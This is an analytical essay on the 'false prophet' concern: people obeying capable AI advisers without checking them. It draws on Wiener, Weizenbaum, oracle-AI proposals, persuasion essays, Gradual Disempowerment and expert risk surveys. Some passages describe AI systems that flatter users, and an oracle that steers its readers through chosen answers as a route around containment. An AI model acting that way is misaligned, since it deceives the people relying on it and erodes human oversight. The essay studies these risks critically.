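# Could capable AI systems become authorities that people obey without scrutiny? The "false prophet" concern

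## What the concern is and the terms it uses

The false prophet concern is the fear that people will obey an AI because it seems knowledgeable, without checking its advice, even when that advice is wrong or serves other ends. This can happen in ordinary situations. For example, a man starts asking an AI assistant for driving directions. They are usually right, so after a few weeks he stops comparing them with the road signs. Then the assistant sends him down a flooded lane, and he drives past a warning sign into the water. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026), a mathematical treatment of AI advisers, gives this example without the flood. Its driver comes to no harm, but after a year he follows the route turn by turn, could not work it out alone, and has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

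The concern extends this pattern to higher-stakes decisions. An AI that is usually right, fluent and persuasive earns people's confidence on questions they can check. They then rely on it for questions they can't check, such as whether to leave a marriage or how a government should respond to a crisis. If the advice is bad, or good only for somebody else, they find out too late, and the AI is not held accountable. Oberman argues that although people are free to ignore advice in any single exchange, the danger builds up over a relationship, because the share of advice they follow can gradually rise without their feeling any loss.

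### The religious image

A biblical prophet claims to pass on the words of God, and his hearers believe him because of who seems to speak through him, not because he is clever. They cannot check the message with God, but they can wait to see whether his predictions come true. Under Deuteronomy 18:22, if what a prophet foretold does not happen, the message did not come from God. Edge Induced Cohesion's *Theological Appendix* (2026), a blog essay, quotes this verse and concludes that a prophet's legitimacy is "ex post, not self-declared".

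This is an awkward test for an adviser because the result comes only after people have acted on the advice. For some questions, such as whether to forgive a brother, it never comes. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a paper on people who bring subjective personal questions to large language models (the systems behind chatbots), notes that most research on reliance concerns tasks with a verifiable answer.

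Deuteronomy 13:1–3 gives a second test, which fits the AI case at least as well. If a prophet's sign comes true and he then calls on the people to serve other gods, they must still refuse him. So a prophet can be false because he is wrong or because of where he leads people, and in the second case a good track record makes him more dangerous.

The prophet comparison is weak in one respect, since few users think that a god speaks through their chatbot. They sense something more like the sum of everything anyone has written down, and that may be enough for them to defer to it. *When Good People Hide Behind Bad AI*, a newsletter piece from AI Humanist, describes how easy it is to make the mistake of assuming that because ChatGPT "knows more than you", it "knows better than you".

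### Who has used the phrase, and of whom

The phrase "false prophet" has no standard definition as applied to AI. Writers use "prophet", "god", "idol" and "oracle" more or less interchangeably, and often the "prophet" they mean is a human.

Unlike the other religious terms, "oracle" has a fairly exact meaning in AI safety. An oracle AI is restricted to answering questions and can act only through the people who read its answers. Oberman traces the idea to proposals by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom in 2012 and by Bostrom in 2014. They hoped that a system unable to act could not act against human interests. From the beginning, people have worried informally that a persuasive oracle can still act through its readers, because they act on its answers. Of the religious terms in use, "oracle" comes closest to the concern, and it doesn't require anyone to worship the AI.

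Other writing on AI risk describes AI as a god. *ASI as the New God* (2024) concerns artificial superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. The dangers it lists nearly match the false prophet concern: people come to believe that the system is infallible, they follow it without critical evaluation, as a dictator's supporters follow him, and officials stop using their own judgement. *Thought Experiment the Deification of AI*, a forum post, puts more emphasis on intimacy. It describes a gentle, attentive system that leads people to give up the habit of questioning without noticing.

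*AI Worship as a New Form of Religion* (McArthur, 2023) lists traits of chatbots that people associate with "a deity or prophet": apparently limitless knowledge, creative powers, freedom from bodily needs, readiness to give guidance, and immortality. The first risk McArthur names is that followers will do dangerous things at the AI's request, or because they read its words as a call to act. He still thinks that AI religions deserve the same respect and legal protection as older ones. He also applies the word "prophet" to users, writing that "everyone will be a prophet" in a religion where anyone can talk to the deity at any hour.

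The personal site Taggart Tech describes today's AI as "more a prophet" than a messiah, because its small miracles point to the greater system that believers expect. The same page also describes a scenario in which large numbers of people take a model's output as unassailable fact and schools accept it as evidence in essays. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics the Perils of AI Predictions* introduces a book on the prophecy theme, the philosopher Carissa Véliz's *Prophecy* (2026), whose subtitle mentions both ancient oracles and AI.

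Religious authors also differ. Leo XIV (2026), in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, a papal message for the Catholic Church's World Day of Social Communications, warns against "naive and unquestioning reliance" on AI as an omniscient "friend" and an "oracle" of all advice. He is mainly concerned with damage to people's capacity to think, and only indirectly with their obeying bad instructions. His encyclical of the same year, *Magnifica Humanitas*, mentions idolatry, but the idol is profit, judging by the passage in Anadolu Agency's *Inside Pope Leo’s AI warning and the Vatican’s challenge to Big Tech*. *When AI Promises Salvation Christians Should Pay Attention*, an opinion piece in the Dallas Express, is closer to the literal phrase "false prophet". It connects a future AI with the speaking image in Revelation 13, and Revelation 19:20 calls the figure who gives that image its voice the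 false prophet. The piece interprets scripture and does not explain how people come to trust a machine.

Some writers use the language of prophecy for people rather than AI systems. *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, by Epstein, describes how Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered a church for the worship of a "Godhead" based on AI. Levandowski closed it in 2021 and announced its return in 2023. But Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, applies the words prophet and oracle to the leaders whom the technology industry promotes. Fauria (2025), in *AI apocalypse?*, likens Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who warns about AI, to a modern-day prophet. Edge Induced Cohesion condemns the false prophecy of people who announce AI's inevitable future and never answer for having been wrong.

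### Terms

**Capability** is how well a system can perform tasks, including persuasion. **Trustworthiness** is how far people can rely on its advice to be accurate, candid about its limits and aimed at the interests of the person advised. A chatbot is capable but untrustworthy if, for example, it compares forty pension funds without arithmetic errors but leaves out the cheapest because its owner earns a commission on the others. A more common failing is **sycophancy**, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes the answer less accurate. People disagree about whether making systems more capable also makes them more trustworthy.

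An **epistemic authority** is a source whose word people take as a reason to believe something, because it is better informed than they are. For example, a forecaster's gale warning gives a skipper a reason to believe that a gale is coming. A **practical authority** is a source whose directives people take as a reason to act. If the harbourmaster closes the port, the skipper has a reason to stay in, even if he thinks the weather is fine. Chatbots mostly begin as epistemic authorities, and the worry is that users start to treat them as practical ones. Some users do ask a chatbot for permission or take its word as a command, which is called **authority projection**.

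A source can have either kind of authority, as defined here, without deserving it, because both depend only on how people treat the source. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) argues that an AI system that exercises power over people is extremely unlikely ever to be a justified authority, if only because rule by computer models is hard to reconcile with a society governing itself.

**Deference** is adopting another's judgement in place of one's own, as when a patient lets a surgeon decide whether to operate. It can be justified or unjustified. Some philosophers defend preemptionism, the view that an authority's word should replace a layperson's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) adds that an AI may displace those reasons more thoroughly than a human expert would, because users impressed by its general success may assume it has already taken their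 reasons into account.

**Overreliance** is relying on an AI system for more than it can do well. A tenant whose translation app handles menus well is probably overrelying on it if he signs a lease based on its translation. Unlike deference, overreliance is a mistake by definition. It also differs from trusting too much. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper on how people choose among AI advisers, treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. It cites earlier findings that people may accept a system's advice despite reservations about the system. A survey in which most people say they distrust AI is therefore only limited evidence of whether they will follow its recommendations.

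**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for it. For example, a nurse might give the dose on the pump's screen even though the chart in her hand shows a different one. The opposite failing, **algorithm aversion**, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than the human alternative.

**Scrutiny** is checking advice against evidence, other sources or one's own reasoning before acting on it. It can be as quick as the driver's glance at the road sign. The test in Deuteronomy 18 comes too late to count, because it can only be applied after the action. People seem to scrutinise advice less when they agree with it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites research in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less closely.

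**Accountability** is being answerable to someone who can demand reasons, correct errors and impose consequences. An engineer whose bridge cracks must explain her calculations to an inquiry and may lose her licence. An AI that gave her the figures faces neither. An article in the University of Chicago's *Wisdom in the News* argues for treating AI as "infrastructure, not authority", because human values depend on culture and context and do not emerge automatically from intelligence. It adds that humans bear the legal responsibility, reputational risk and moral consequences of what AI agents do. RAND's commentary *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) applies this idea to faith, arguing that believers have always trusted in forces beyond their understanding, but that clergy, texts and communities with long traditions of accountability mediated that trust. This view is generous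 to the clergy, although a congregation can at least dismiss its minister.

### Two neighbouring fears

Much writing about AI risk concerns takeover, in which an AI seizes control by force or hacking. In the false prophet case, people hand power to the AI by obeying it. Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays*, a collection of expert views, includes a chapter whose contributors fear that most people will let AI make their decisions because it is comfortable, and that even those who see the danger will give in "with a despondent shrug". The two concerns can overlap. *Artificial Influence* (2023) treats persuasion by AI as a possible contributor to the loss of human control, and an AI that wanted power would have less need for force or hacking if people already did as it suggested. But the false prophet concern does not require an AI that wants power, and the assistant that sent the driver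 into the flood was not seeking any.

Disinformation is also a separate concern. It involves a person using AI to make, for example, a forged video or a thousand fake reviews, and it works best if the audience never learns that AI was involved. The follower of a false prophet knows he is consulting an AI and believes it partly for that reason. The remedies therefore differ too. Leo XIV, who discusses deepfakes separately from unquestioning reliance, asks for clear labels on AI-generated content. These labels may protect someone from a forged speech, but they don't help a person who went to a chatbot because he wanted a machine's opinion.

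Some cases are close to disinformation. McArthur points out that private companies own the chatbots and could steer worshippers towards certain products or candidates, or incite them against the company's critics. As in disinformation, humans would be doing the deceiving. The case still falls within the false prophet concern because the followers would be obeying the AI without checking whose interests its advice served.

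### Three positions

Writers who raise this concern argue that a sufficiently capable AI would become an authority that people obey without scrutiny, and that this could do serious harm even if the AI never used force. Some philosophers respond that it is reasonable to defer to a better judge, whether a doctor or a machine. Others argue that the real authority lies with the people and institutions behind the machine. Leo XIV leans towards this view when he writes of the "handful of companies" behind AI.

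## The case that a capable AI would become an authority nobody checks

Writers have worried about machines as authorities since the 1960s, but most of them supplied a piece of the argument rather than the whole. In its strongest form it has five steps:

1. AI advice becomes better than most people's own judgement in many fields.
2. People and organisations that simply follow the advice do better than those that check all of it, so competition rewards not checking.
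3. The advice outruns what people understand, and they become less able to check it even when they want to.
4. Nobody can question, punish or vote out the AI as they could a human authority.
5. An error in the advice, or an aim that doesn't match what people want, therefore passes straight into action.

A capable AI could become an authority nobody checks even if each person who defers to it acts sensibly on what they know at the time. Telling people to be more careful is therefore a weak response.

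### A finance ministry takes advice

Suppose a finance ministry buys an AI adviser to forecast tax revenue. Officials run it alongside the ministry's economists for the first year and find that its forecasts miss by 1 per cent, while the economists' miss by 3 per cent (step 1). Nothing has gone wrong yet, and it would be odd for officials to prefer the economists' less accurate forecasts.

The ministry then starts asking the adviser when and how to borrow. Its recommendations arrive overnight and are out of date within days, but the debt committee takes two weeks to review one. A neighbouring country has dropped its own review and borrows slightly more cheaply. The minister reduces the committee's review to a signature (step 2). She could have prevented the trouble at this stage, and given up little, by keeping the two-week review for the largest decisions and letting the small ones through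 without it.

Over the next six years the forecasting unit shrinks from forty economists to six, because few graduates train for work that a machine does better. The six who remain can report what the adviser recommends but can't judge whether it is right (step 3). The ministry could still have bought a second system from another supplier and paid someone to investigate whenever the two disagreed.

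When a parliamentary committee summons the minister, she says she followed the best advice available. The AI adviser gives clear reasons when asked, but nobody can tell whether those reasons produced its recommendation. Voters remove the minister at the next election, and her successor keeps the adviser (step 4). The committee would have discovered that the first minister couldn't defend each decision in her own words if the law had required her to do so.

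The ministry told the adviser to minimise interest payments over five years. Short loans usually carry lower interest than long ones, so the adviser recommends shorter and shorter loans, and payments fall for four years. Then interest rates jump. The government has to replace half its debt within a year at the new rates, and it closes hospitals to pay the interest (step 5). The adviser has done exactly what the ministry asked. The economists who left would probably have seen the danger, which is an old one in public finance.

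### Wiener and Weizenbaum

The ministry's mistake is the one that most worried Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He retells W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a talisman for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death at work. Wiener expected machines that learn to be just as literal, giving people what they ask for rather than what they should have asked for. People normally notice such a mistake partway, when they compare where they are with where they meant to go, and turn back. They can't do that if they cannot inspect the machine until it has reached its goal. Wiener wrote that he would have hated to ride in the first trial of a self-regulating car unless it had a handle that let him take over when it headed for a tree.

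Wiener made the argument in step 3 more than half a century before ChatGPT. In an earlier article in *Science*, which IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) quotes, he warned that automatic programming may deprive designers and operators of "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which a machine reaches its conclusions. He added that the power to change the machine's course is therefore not enough to prevent a disaster. People also need to know when to use it.

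Wiener also gave a reason, unrelated to competition, why people would accept such an arrangement. He describes "gadget worshipers", the engineers and managers who are impatient with human unpredictability. He thought the machine attracts them partly because they can shift responsibility for a dangerous decision onto a device with "a presumed objectivity". He compares this with a firing squad in which some of the rifles hold blanks, so that no soldier has to believe he fired a fatal shot. He admits that the motive is hard to prove in any particular case. But if he is right, step 4 is part of the appeal, because a minister can blame the machine for advice he only passed on, but shares the blame if he checked it.

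Wiener did not believe step 1. He thought that the computers of his day were nearly useless with vague ideas and that no translation machine deserved trust when anything momentous depended on it. He feared that people would defer to machines less capable than themselves. He proposed putting a human critic inside the process. A translation machine would offer several versions of each sentence and an expert linguist would choose among them, and a diagnostic machine would pick out relevant signs but leave the diagnosis to the doctor. He wrote that the machines would help people only "at the cost of supreme demands upon our honesty and our intelligence".

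Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. If a user typed that her mother took care of her, it asked who else in her family did, though it had no knowledge of mothers or of care. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalls that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so that she could continue in private. He was more dismayed that some psychiatrists proposed developing such programs into automatic therapy.

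The ELIZA episode is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. ELIZA gave hardly any advice, so the episode shows that people will confide in a simple machine, but not that they will obey one. Other parts of Weizenbaum's book are more relevant. He describes large programs that many programmers have patched over the years until nobody understands them, although the organisations that own them can no longer do without them. He also describes how people used the Pentagon's computers to turn reports of the secret bombing of Cambodia into false ones, which senior officials believed partly because they came from a computer.

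Both men's worries apply even to a machine that isn't capable, because people may stop checking one that only seems to know better. But a poor machine's mistakes soon show, which gives its users a chance to learn. The modern argument is harder to answer because it starts from a machine that really does give better advice, so its users have good reason to be pleased with it.

### The oracle and its reader

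Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 paper on oracle AI, *Thinking Inside the Box*, discusses precautions such as physically isolating the machine and resetting it after each question so that it cannot pursue a plan across many conversations. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

These precautions can't isolate the machine from the person who reads its answers, since the answers are the reason for building it. In the comments on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay on the limits of prediction, one reader pointed out that even an oracle can act, by choosing answers that lead people to further its intentions. Another replied that such a system is really an agent that communicates through answers, and that its makers have failed to build an oracle. The reply seems right by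 definition, but it doesn't help the person reading the answers, who sees the same text in both cases.

The second commenter also suggested asking the oracle for plans to solve problems, rather than for predictions. That makes the oracle much more useful, but it also gives the reader much more to check. A plan for a national budget contains hundreds of choices, and the reader may have no opinion on most of them.

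The false prophet concern doesn't require the oracle to have intentions of its own. If its reader carries out every answer, a mistaken oracle has the same effect as a mistaken AI that acts on its own. The arrangement's safety depends on the reader's willingness to refuse, and steps 2 and 3 describe how he loses that willingness.

### Losing control through persuasion

Two essays from the early 2020s discuss whether persuasive AI could cause people to lose control before any AI was able to seize it. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, lists technologies that already existed in weak form, including software that works out which messages succeed, feeds that select what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise a user on how to persuade someone. Political and religious groups would use these tools to recruit outsiders and keep their own members loyal. He expects this to produce fewer,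 stronger ideologies whose followers are harder to reach with evidence.

People in this story still vote, run the companies and keep all their other formal powers, but they get worse at noticing when they are wrong, including about the dangers of AI. Kokotajlo treats this as a loss of control because he thinks the date that matters is when people can no longer reduce the risk, which may come well before any takeover. He expected persuasion to advance slowly and defences to improve, and gave only 5 per cent credence to this problem being more important than AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

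Kokotajlo's tools mostly strengthen authorities that people already have, such as a party or a church. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021), which draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, describes something closer to a false prophet. Barnes imagines an "assistant bot" that answers everyday questions so well, and sounds so wise, that the user trusts it above his friends on questions he can't check. He lets it summarise the news and gets locked in to the product.

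People come to trust a plumber who has been honest about small repairs in the same way, without being tricked. Barnes thinks this trust could go wrong with an AI because of how companies train these systems. If they train on customers' ratings, they reward correct answers only where customers can recognise them, and elsewhere they reward answers that customers like. The same assistant could therefore be accurate about train times but flattering about politics, and users couldn't judge its political answers by its record on trains. In the scenario Barnes considers most likely, assistants learn to give strong arguments for what the user already believes and weak versions of the other side's.

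She also points out that such an adviser wouldn't have to convince anyone permanently, as long as people trusted it above other sources and came back before the effect wore off.

Barnes gave a 30 per cent chance that an assistant bot would be technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning. She gave 15 per cent for a stronger kind of persuasion, in which people come to trust an AI above other sources about half the time, even after a warning that it may lie. She called these "very made-up numbers". She also thought persuasion, as a problem distinct from alignment, was perhaps ten times smaller than standard alignment failure scenarios.

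Her doubts are reasonable. Evolution should have made people hard for strangers to manipulate, and political canvassing seems to have little effect. Only about 5 per cent of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. But canvassers are strangers who stay for a few minutes, and Barnes thinks an AI that someone talks to every day may influence them more like an opinionated and charismatic spouse would. Both essays were written before most people had used a chatbot, and researchers have since tested AI persuasion directly.

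### Culture and the state

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most developed account of how whole institutions might come to follow AI judgement. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they could not run without human labour and thought. As AI replaces that contribution, people could lose their influence even if no AI plots against them. Their discussion of culture and the state bears directly on the question of authority, though their account of the economy goes well beyond it.

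Kulveit and colleagues imagine a culture in which people get their news and analysis through AI systems that select and interpret it, and turn to AI for advice, therapy and company. Societies have learned to live with earlier dangers, such as online radicalisation, by slowly becoming aware of them. Kulveit and colleagues call these defences "cultural antibodies" and fear that AI will produce new kinds of persuasion faster than people can develop them. Doing without AI may also become impractical, which they compare to needing a lawyer to deal with the legal system. The comparison is good, although a client can ask a different lawyer for a second opinion and the other side has a lawyer too.

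In government, elections continue and politicians still formally make the decisions, but they increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. A committee can question a human official and hold him to account, but an AI's reasoning may be too complex for people to review, or they may need more AI to review it. Oversight boards may continue to exist without having much control. Kulveit and colleagues also stress that governments have always depended on officials and soldiers who could refuse an order, and that this check disappears when machines do the work.

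This is the fullest support in print for step 4, but it consists of reasoning and historical analogy. Its best analogy is with states that rely on oil revenue, which need less tax from their citizens and respond less to them. The analogy supports the claim that governments neglect people they don't need, but it isn't evidence about whether ministers would stop examining the advice they receive.

### How well the steps hold up

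Heninger and Johnson give a reason to doubt step 1, at least for some subjects. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. After about ten days, detailed weather forecasts are worse than a guess based on the local historical climate, and greater intelligence can't restore the lost information. They think some human behaviour may be unpredictable in the same way.

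Step 1 still holds despite this limit, mainly because it only requires advice that is better than most people's. A good adviser can also work around what it can't predict. One commenter on the essay gives the example of an expert pinball player, who keeps the ball where he can still control it. But the limit adds a danger, because if an AI is excellent at questions below it and just as fluent above it, users have no easy way to tell which kind of question they have asked.

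Step 2 is the weakest. Kulveit and colleagues write that companies with strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage against those that cede substantial control to AI, and might become uncompetitive. A simple calculation shows when this prediction should come true. Suppose that an adviser makes one mistake in every 100 decisions, that each mistake costs £1 million and that a check catches half of them. Checking then saves an average of £5,000 per decision, so it is worth doing if it costs £1,000. If the adviser improves to one mistake in 1,000, the same check saves only £500, which is less than it costs, so better advice does weaken the case for checking.

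But if each mistake costs £100 million, checking saves £50,000 per decision even with the better adviser. Competition should therefore reward checking on the decisions that matter most, provided that whoever skips the check also bears the loss, which often isn't the case. In every year without a disaster, a ministry that skips its reviews looks better than one that carries them out, and the minister may have retired by the time a disaster comes. Airlines differ because a crash is immediate and public, and regulators can ground the fleet. So step 2 is plausible where losses are rare and late, or fall on other people, but doubtful elsewhere.

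It also compares only following everything with checking everything. A firm that checked just its ten largest decisions each year would lose very little time to competitors that checked nothing, and it might outlast them.

The evidence for step 3 is better. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people stop investing in a skill once they expect machines to take it over, so expertise can shrink before the machines are good at the job. The loss of expertise also makes step 2 more likely. If the remaining experts catch one mistake in ten instead of one in two, there is less reason to have them check.

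However, checking does not always require understanding. Wiener suggested testing a machine that translates English into Danish by having an independent machine translate the Danish back, so that an English speaker who knows no Danish can compare the result with the original. He regarded this test as necessary but not sufficient. It also requires an original to compare with, which does not exist for a question such as the right level of public debt.

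On step 4, a ministry can't punish its software, but it can cancel the contract, and users can ask an AI for its reasons. One of Barnes's scenarios shows how little asking might achieve. Governments require AI systems to explain themselves but never properly define a correct explanation, so developers train the systems to produce reasons that sound plausible. Step 5 follows largely from the earlier steps. If people have stopped checking the adviser's recommendations and can't hold it to account, nothing stops them from carrying out a bad one.

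### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view they include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas historically people have organised, fought over new technologies and changed course. He borrows an image from the historian Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. If he is right, step 2 is doubtful, because people can change what competition rewards. For example, after one ministry's disaster, parliaments elsewhere might require every finance ministry to keep its reviews.

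In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues had already considered a version of this objection, that people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answered "not necessarily", because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing people would use their money to influence governments and public opinion, weakening the institutions that might have resisted. Protection by one institution can also create a new dependence. If the state shields people from harmful AI-made culture, for example, it gains power over what they see and read.

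Jedlička somewhat overstates his case, since *Gradual Disempowerment* does allow for resistance, in the form of "cultural antibodies", but claims they would develop too slowly. That claim explains how resistance could fail without establishing that it would, and neither side has evidence about whether resistance would develop fast enough. Jedlička's alternative is not very comforting either, since he expects the prospect of advanced AI to provoke serious social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

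People also have to see a problem before they can resist it, and one of Jedlička's own examples suggests that they might not. He cites the sociologist Robert Merton on self-fulfilling prophecies. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank does fail. Something similar could happen with the finance ministry's adviser. Once investors knew that the ministry always followed its advice, they would have reason to act on its forecasts themselves. Some of the forecasts would come true for that reason alone, and the public would see an adviser with an excellent record.

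## How risk analyses describe overreliance as a path to harm

Researchers who compile lists of AI risks call much of the false prophet concern "overreliance". Their lists help show how the concern compares with other dangers, but they also split it into parts, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

### Two entries in a long list

MIT researchers maintain a public database called the AI Risk Repository. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it. They searched for documents that classify the risks of AI, found 17,288 articles, and kept 43. Experts later recommended another 31 that qualified. From these 74 documents, the team extracted 1,725 risks and sorted most of them into 24 categories. The database records risks that people have raised in print, whether or not they have ever happened.

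Two of its categories cover most of the risks of overreliance. Category 5.1, "overreliance and unsafe use", concerns people who become emotionally or materially dependent on AI systems because they trust them, rely on them or treat them as human. Somebody may then exploit their trust, or they may use an AI where they shouldn't, such as in a medical emergency. Category 5.2, "loss of human agency and autonomy", concerns people who delegate key decisions to AI, or who have less control because AI systems make the decisions. They may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape their own lives, or become "cognitively enfeebled".

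The driver who followed his assistant into the flood belongs in 5.1, and the finance ministry that reduced its review to a signature belongs in 5.2. The ministry would belong there even if the adviser had never made a mistake, because 5.2 counts dependence itself as a harm.

Other parts of the false prophet concern are in different categories of the repository, because Slattery and colleagues assigned each risk to the single category that fitted it best. An AI's ability to persuade is under "dangerous capabilities", wrong answers that people believe are under "false or misleading information", and reasoning that nobody can follow well enough to correct is under lack of transparency. No single entry covers the whole concern, so a low score for overreliance wouldn't mean a low score for the concern.

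The repository also sorts risks by cause, but overreliance is hard to classify this way. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose and a nurse administers it, the harm depends on both the chatbot's error and the nurse's action. Slattery and colleagues put 21 per cent of the risks they could classify by cause into an "other" group, for cases where the cause was unclear or lay in the interaction between people and AI. They found that existing lists rarely explain how such interactions work.

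### How bad experts expect it to be

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the repository's 24 categories. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

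Experts rated the severity of risks only in their own fields. The panel included 111 people who claimed expertise in overreliance and 127 in loss of agency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. "Substantial" harm could mean between one and 99 deaths. "Catastrophic" harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something the researchers considered comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

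Overreliance came 20th out of 24 for severity. Dangerous capabilities had one of the highest average scores, 3.49 out of 5, and the experts gave it a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changed. But taken literally, their average estimates put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 5 per cent or more for every risk, including overreliance, even with precautions.

It would be unwise to take this estimate literally. Saeri and colleagues point out that the participants did not have records of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. In earlier research, subject experts often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records did. The format may also have raised the estimate, because somebody dividing 100 points among five boxes might put five in the worst box simply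 to avoid ruling it out. One of the participating experts noticed that precautions shifted the overreliance ratings by about five points, and wondered how much of that shift came from people's liking for round numbers.

The ranking is probably more informative than the probabilities, though not by much. Only 0.05 points separated the most severe risk from the fifth.

### Why it ranked both 20th and 8th

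Overreliance ranked differently on another question in the same survey, coming eighth when all the experts could choose the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may pick risks outside their own field because those risks are prominent, or that they may care about something the severity scale leaves out.

The scale omits the loss of skills and of the habit of making up one's own mind. It covers ten kinds of harm: physical injury, financial loss, damage to infrastructure, to property and to the environment, harmful content, discrimination, and losses of rights, democracy and privacy. If most people in a country let an AI choose their careers and spouses, an expert using this scale might rate the harm as negligible until somebody died, lost money or lost a legal right.

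The ranking therefore depends partly on whether dependence is bad in itself or only because of what it leads to. Category 5.2 allows that dependence may be bad in itself, but the severity scale mostly measures its consequences.

Even on the second view, the survey probably understates the importance of overreliance. False or misleading information ranked fifth for severity, with an estimated 12.8 per cent chance of catastrophe if nothing changed. Under the definition the experts saw, the harm comes from people holding false beliefs and making decisions based on them. A false answer does little damage if everyone who receives it checks it first. Checking would also reduce some of the harm from persuasive AI, which the experts rated under dangerous capabilities. Some of the harm in these higher-ranking categories must therefore depend on overreliance.

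It is unknown how much of the harm the experts expected from false information depends on people trusting AI systems without checking. The experts rated each risk separately, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of the risks overlap or interact. It would have been more useful here to ask the experts how much less harm they would expect from false information if people checked what AI systems told them.

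### The experts' reasons

The published comments on overreliance mostly describe a gradual process. One expert feared a slow loss of critical judgement that goes unnoticed, reinforces itself and becomes very hard to reverse once institutions depend on AI. Another thought generative AI was a problem because it is nearly accurate, so users gradually lose their suspicion and trust it with everything, although it can still make very large errors. A third gave the concrete example of lawyers who had submitted briefs containing AI fabrications, which could easily cost $10,000 in a single case.

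On loss of agency, one expert expected society to become so dependent on millions of interacting AI agents that it could not switch them off to find out what went wrong. Another imagined people handing more and more decisions to tools owned by the same two companies, which would weaken people's critical thinking and increase the owners' influence. A third put the chance of severe harm at 10 per cent, citing reports that linked suicides to the use of AI for conversation or therapy. One participant put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, or 5 per cent with precautions, because of gradual disempowerment, the process Kulveit and colleagues describe.

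These reasons become less concrete as the predicted harm grows. The lawyers' briefs exist and the suicides happened, though the AI's part in some of the deaths is disputed. The predicted catastrophes rest on arguments about what dependence might lead to. Those arguments may be right, but agreement among experts who have read the same arguments adds less support than agreement among people who have seen the harm happen.

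### Who should deal with it

Across nearly all the risks, the panel assigned the most responsibility to companies that develop general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable, but at most moderately responsible. It also rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance.

The experts agreed less in their comments on reliance specifically. One argued that businesses that buy or license a model can ignore even effective safeguards, and have reasons to do so. For example, a hospital might remove a screen where doctors record their own diagnosis before seeing the model's, because it slows down the clinic. It would be odd to blame the developer for that. One participant held the user primarily responsible for loss of agency, since the user decides what to delegate. Another gave developers the highest rating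 because their design choices come before anybody else's.

Overreliance is unusual among AI risks because the person harmed often takes the last step himself. But developers and employers largely control whether a user has time to check an answer and something to check it against, which weakens the case for holding users responsible. The panel's general view seems right for most cases, with more weight on employers than the panel gave them overall. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many parties share responsibility, nobody may hold it in practice. They also think that disagreements about responsibility are mostly about values, so more data won't settle them.

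### From trust to unchecked answers

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains more of the mechanism than the risk lists do. It defines overreliance as relying on a language model beyond its capabilities, which includes both accepting a wrong answer and delegating a decision that the person should have kept. Overreliance is usually unintentional. A programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole has overrelied on the model, even if she knew enough to spot the hole. The paper distinguishes overreliance from overdependence, a lasting pattern of substituting the AI for one's own judgement and learning.

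As early as 1997, Parasuraman and Riley classed overreliance on automation as "misuse" and underreliance as "disuse". MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the Delphi study, nevertheless lists overreliance among the emerging risks. This is reasonable, since the automation of 1997 did not advise people on personal matters such as divorce.

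These risk analyses describe roughly the same causal chain. People trust a system more than it deserves, so they stop checking its answers. An error then goes unnoticed and does harm, perhaps in many places at once. The evidence is strongest for the early steps and weaker for the later ones.

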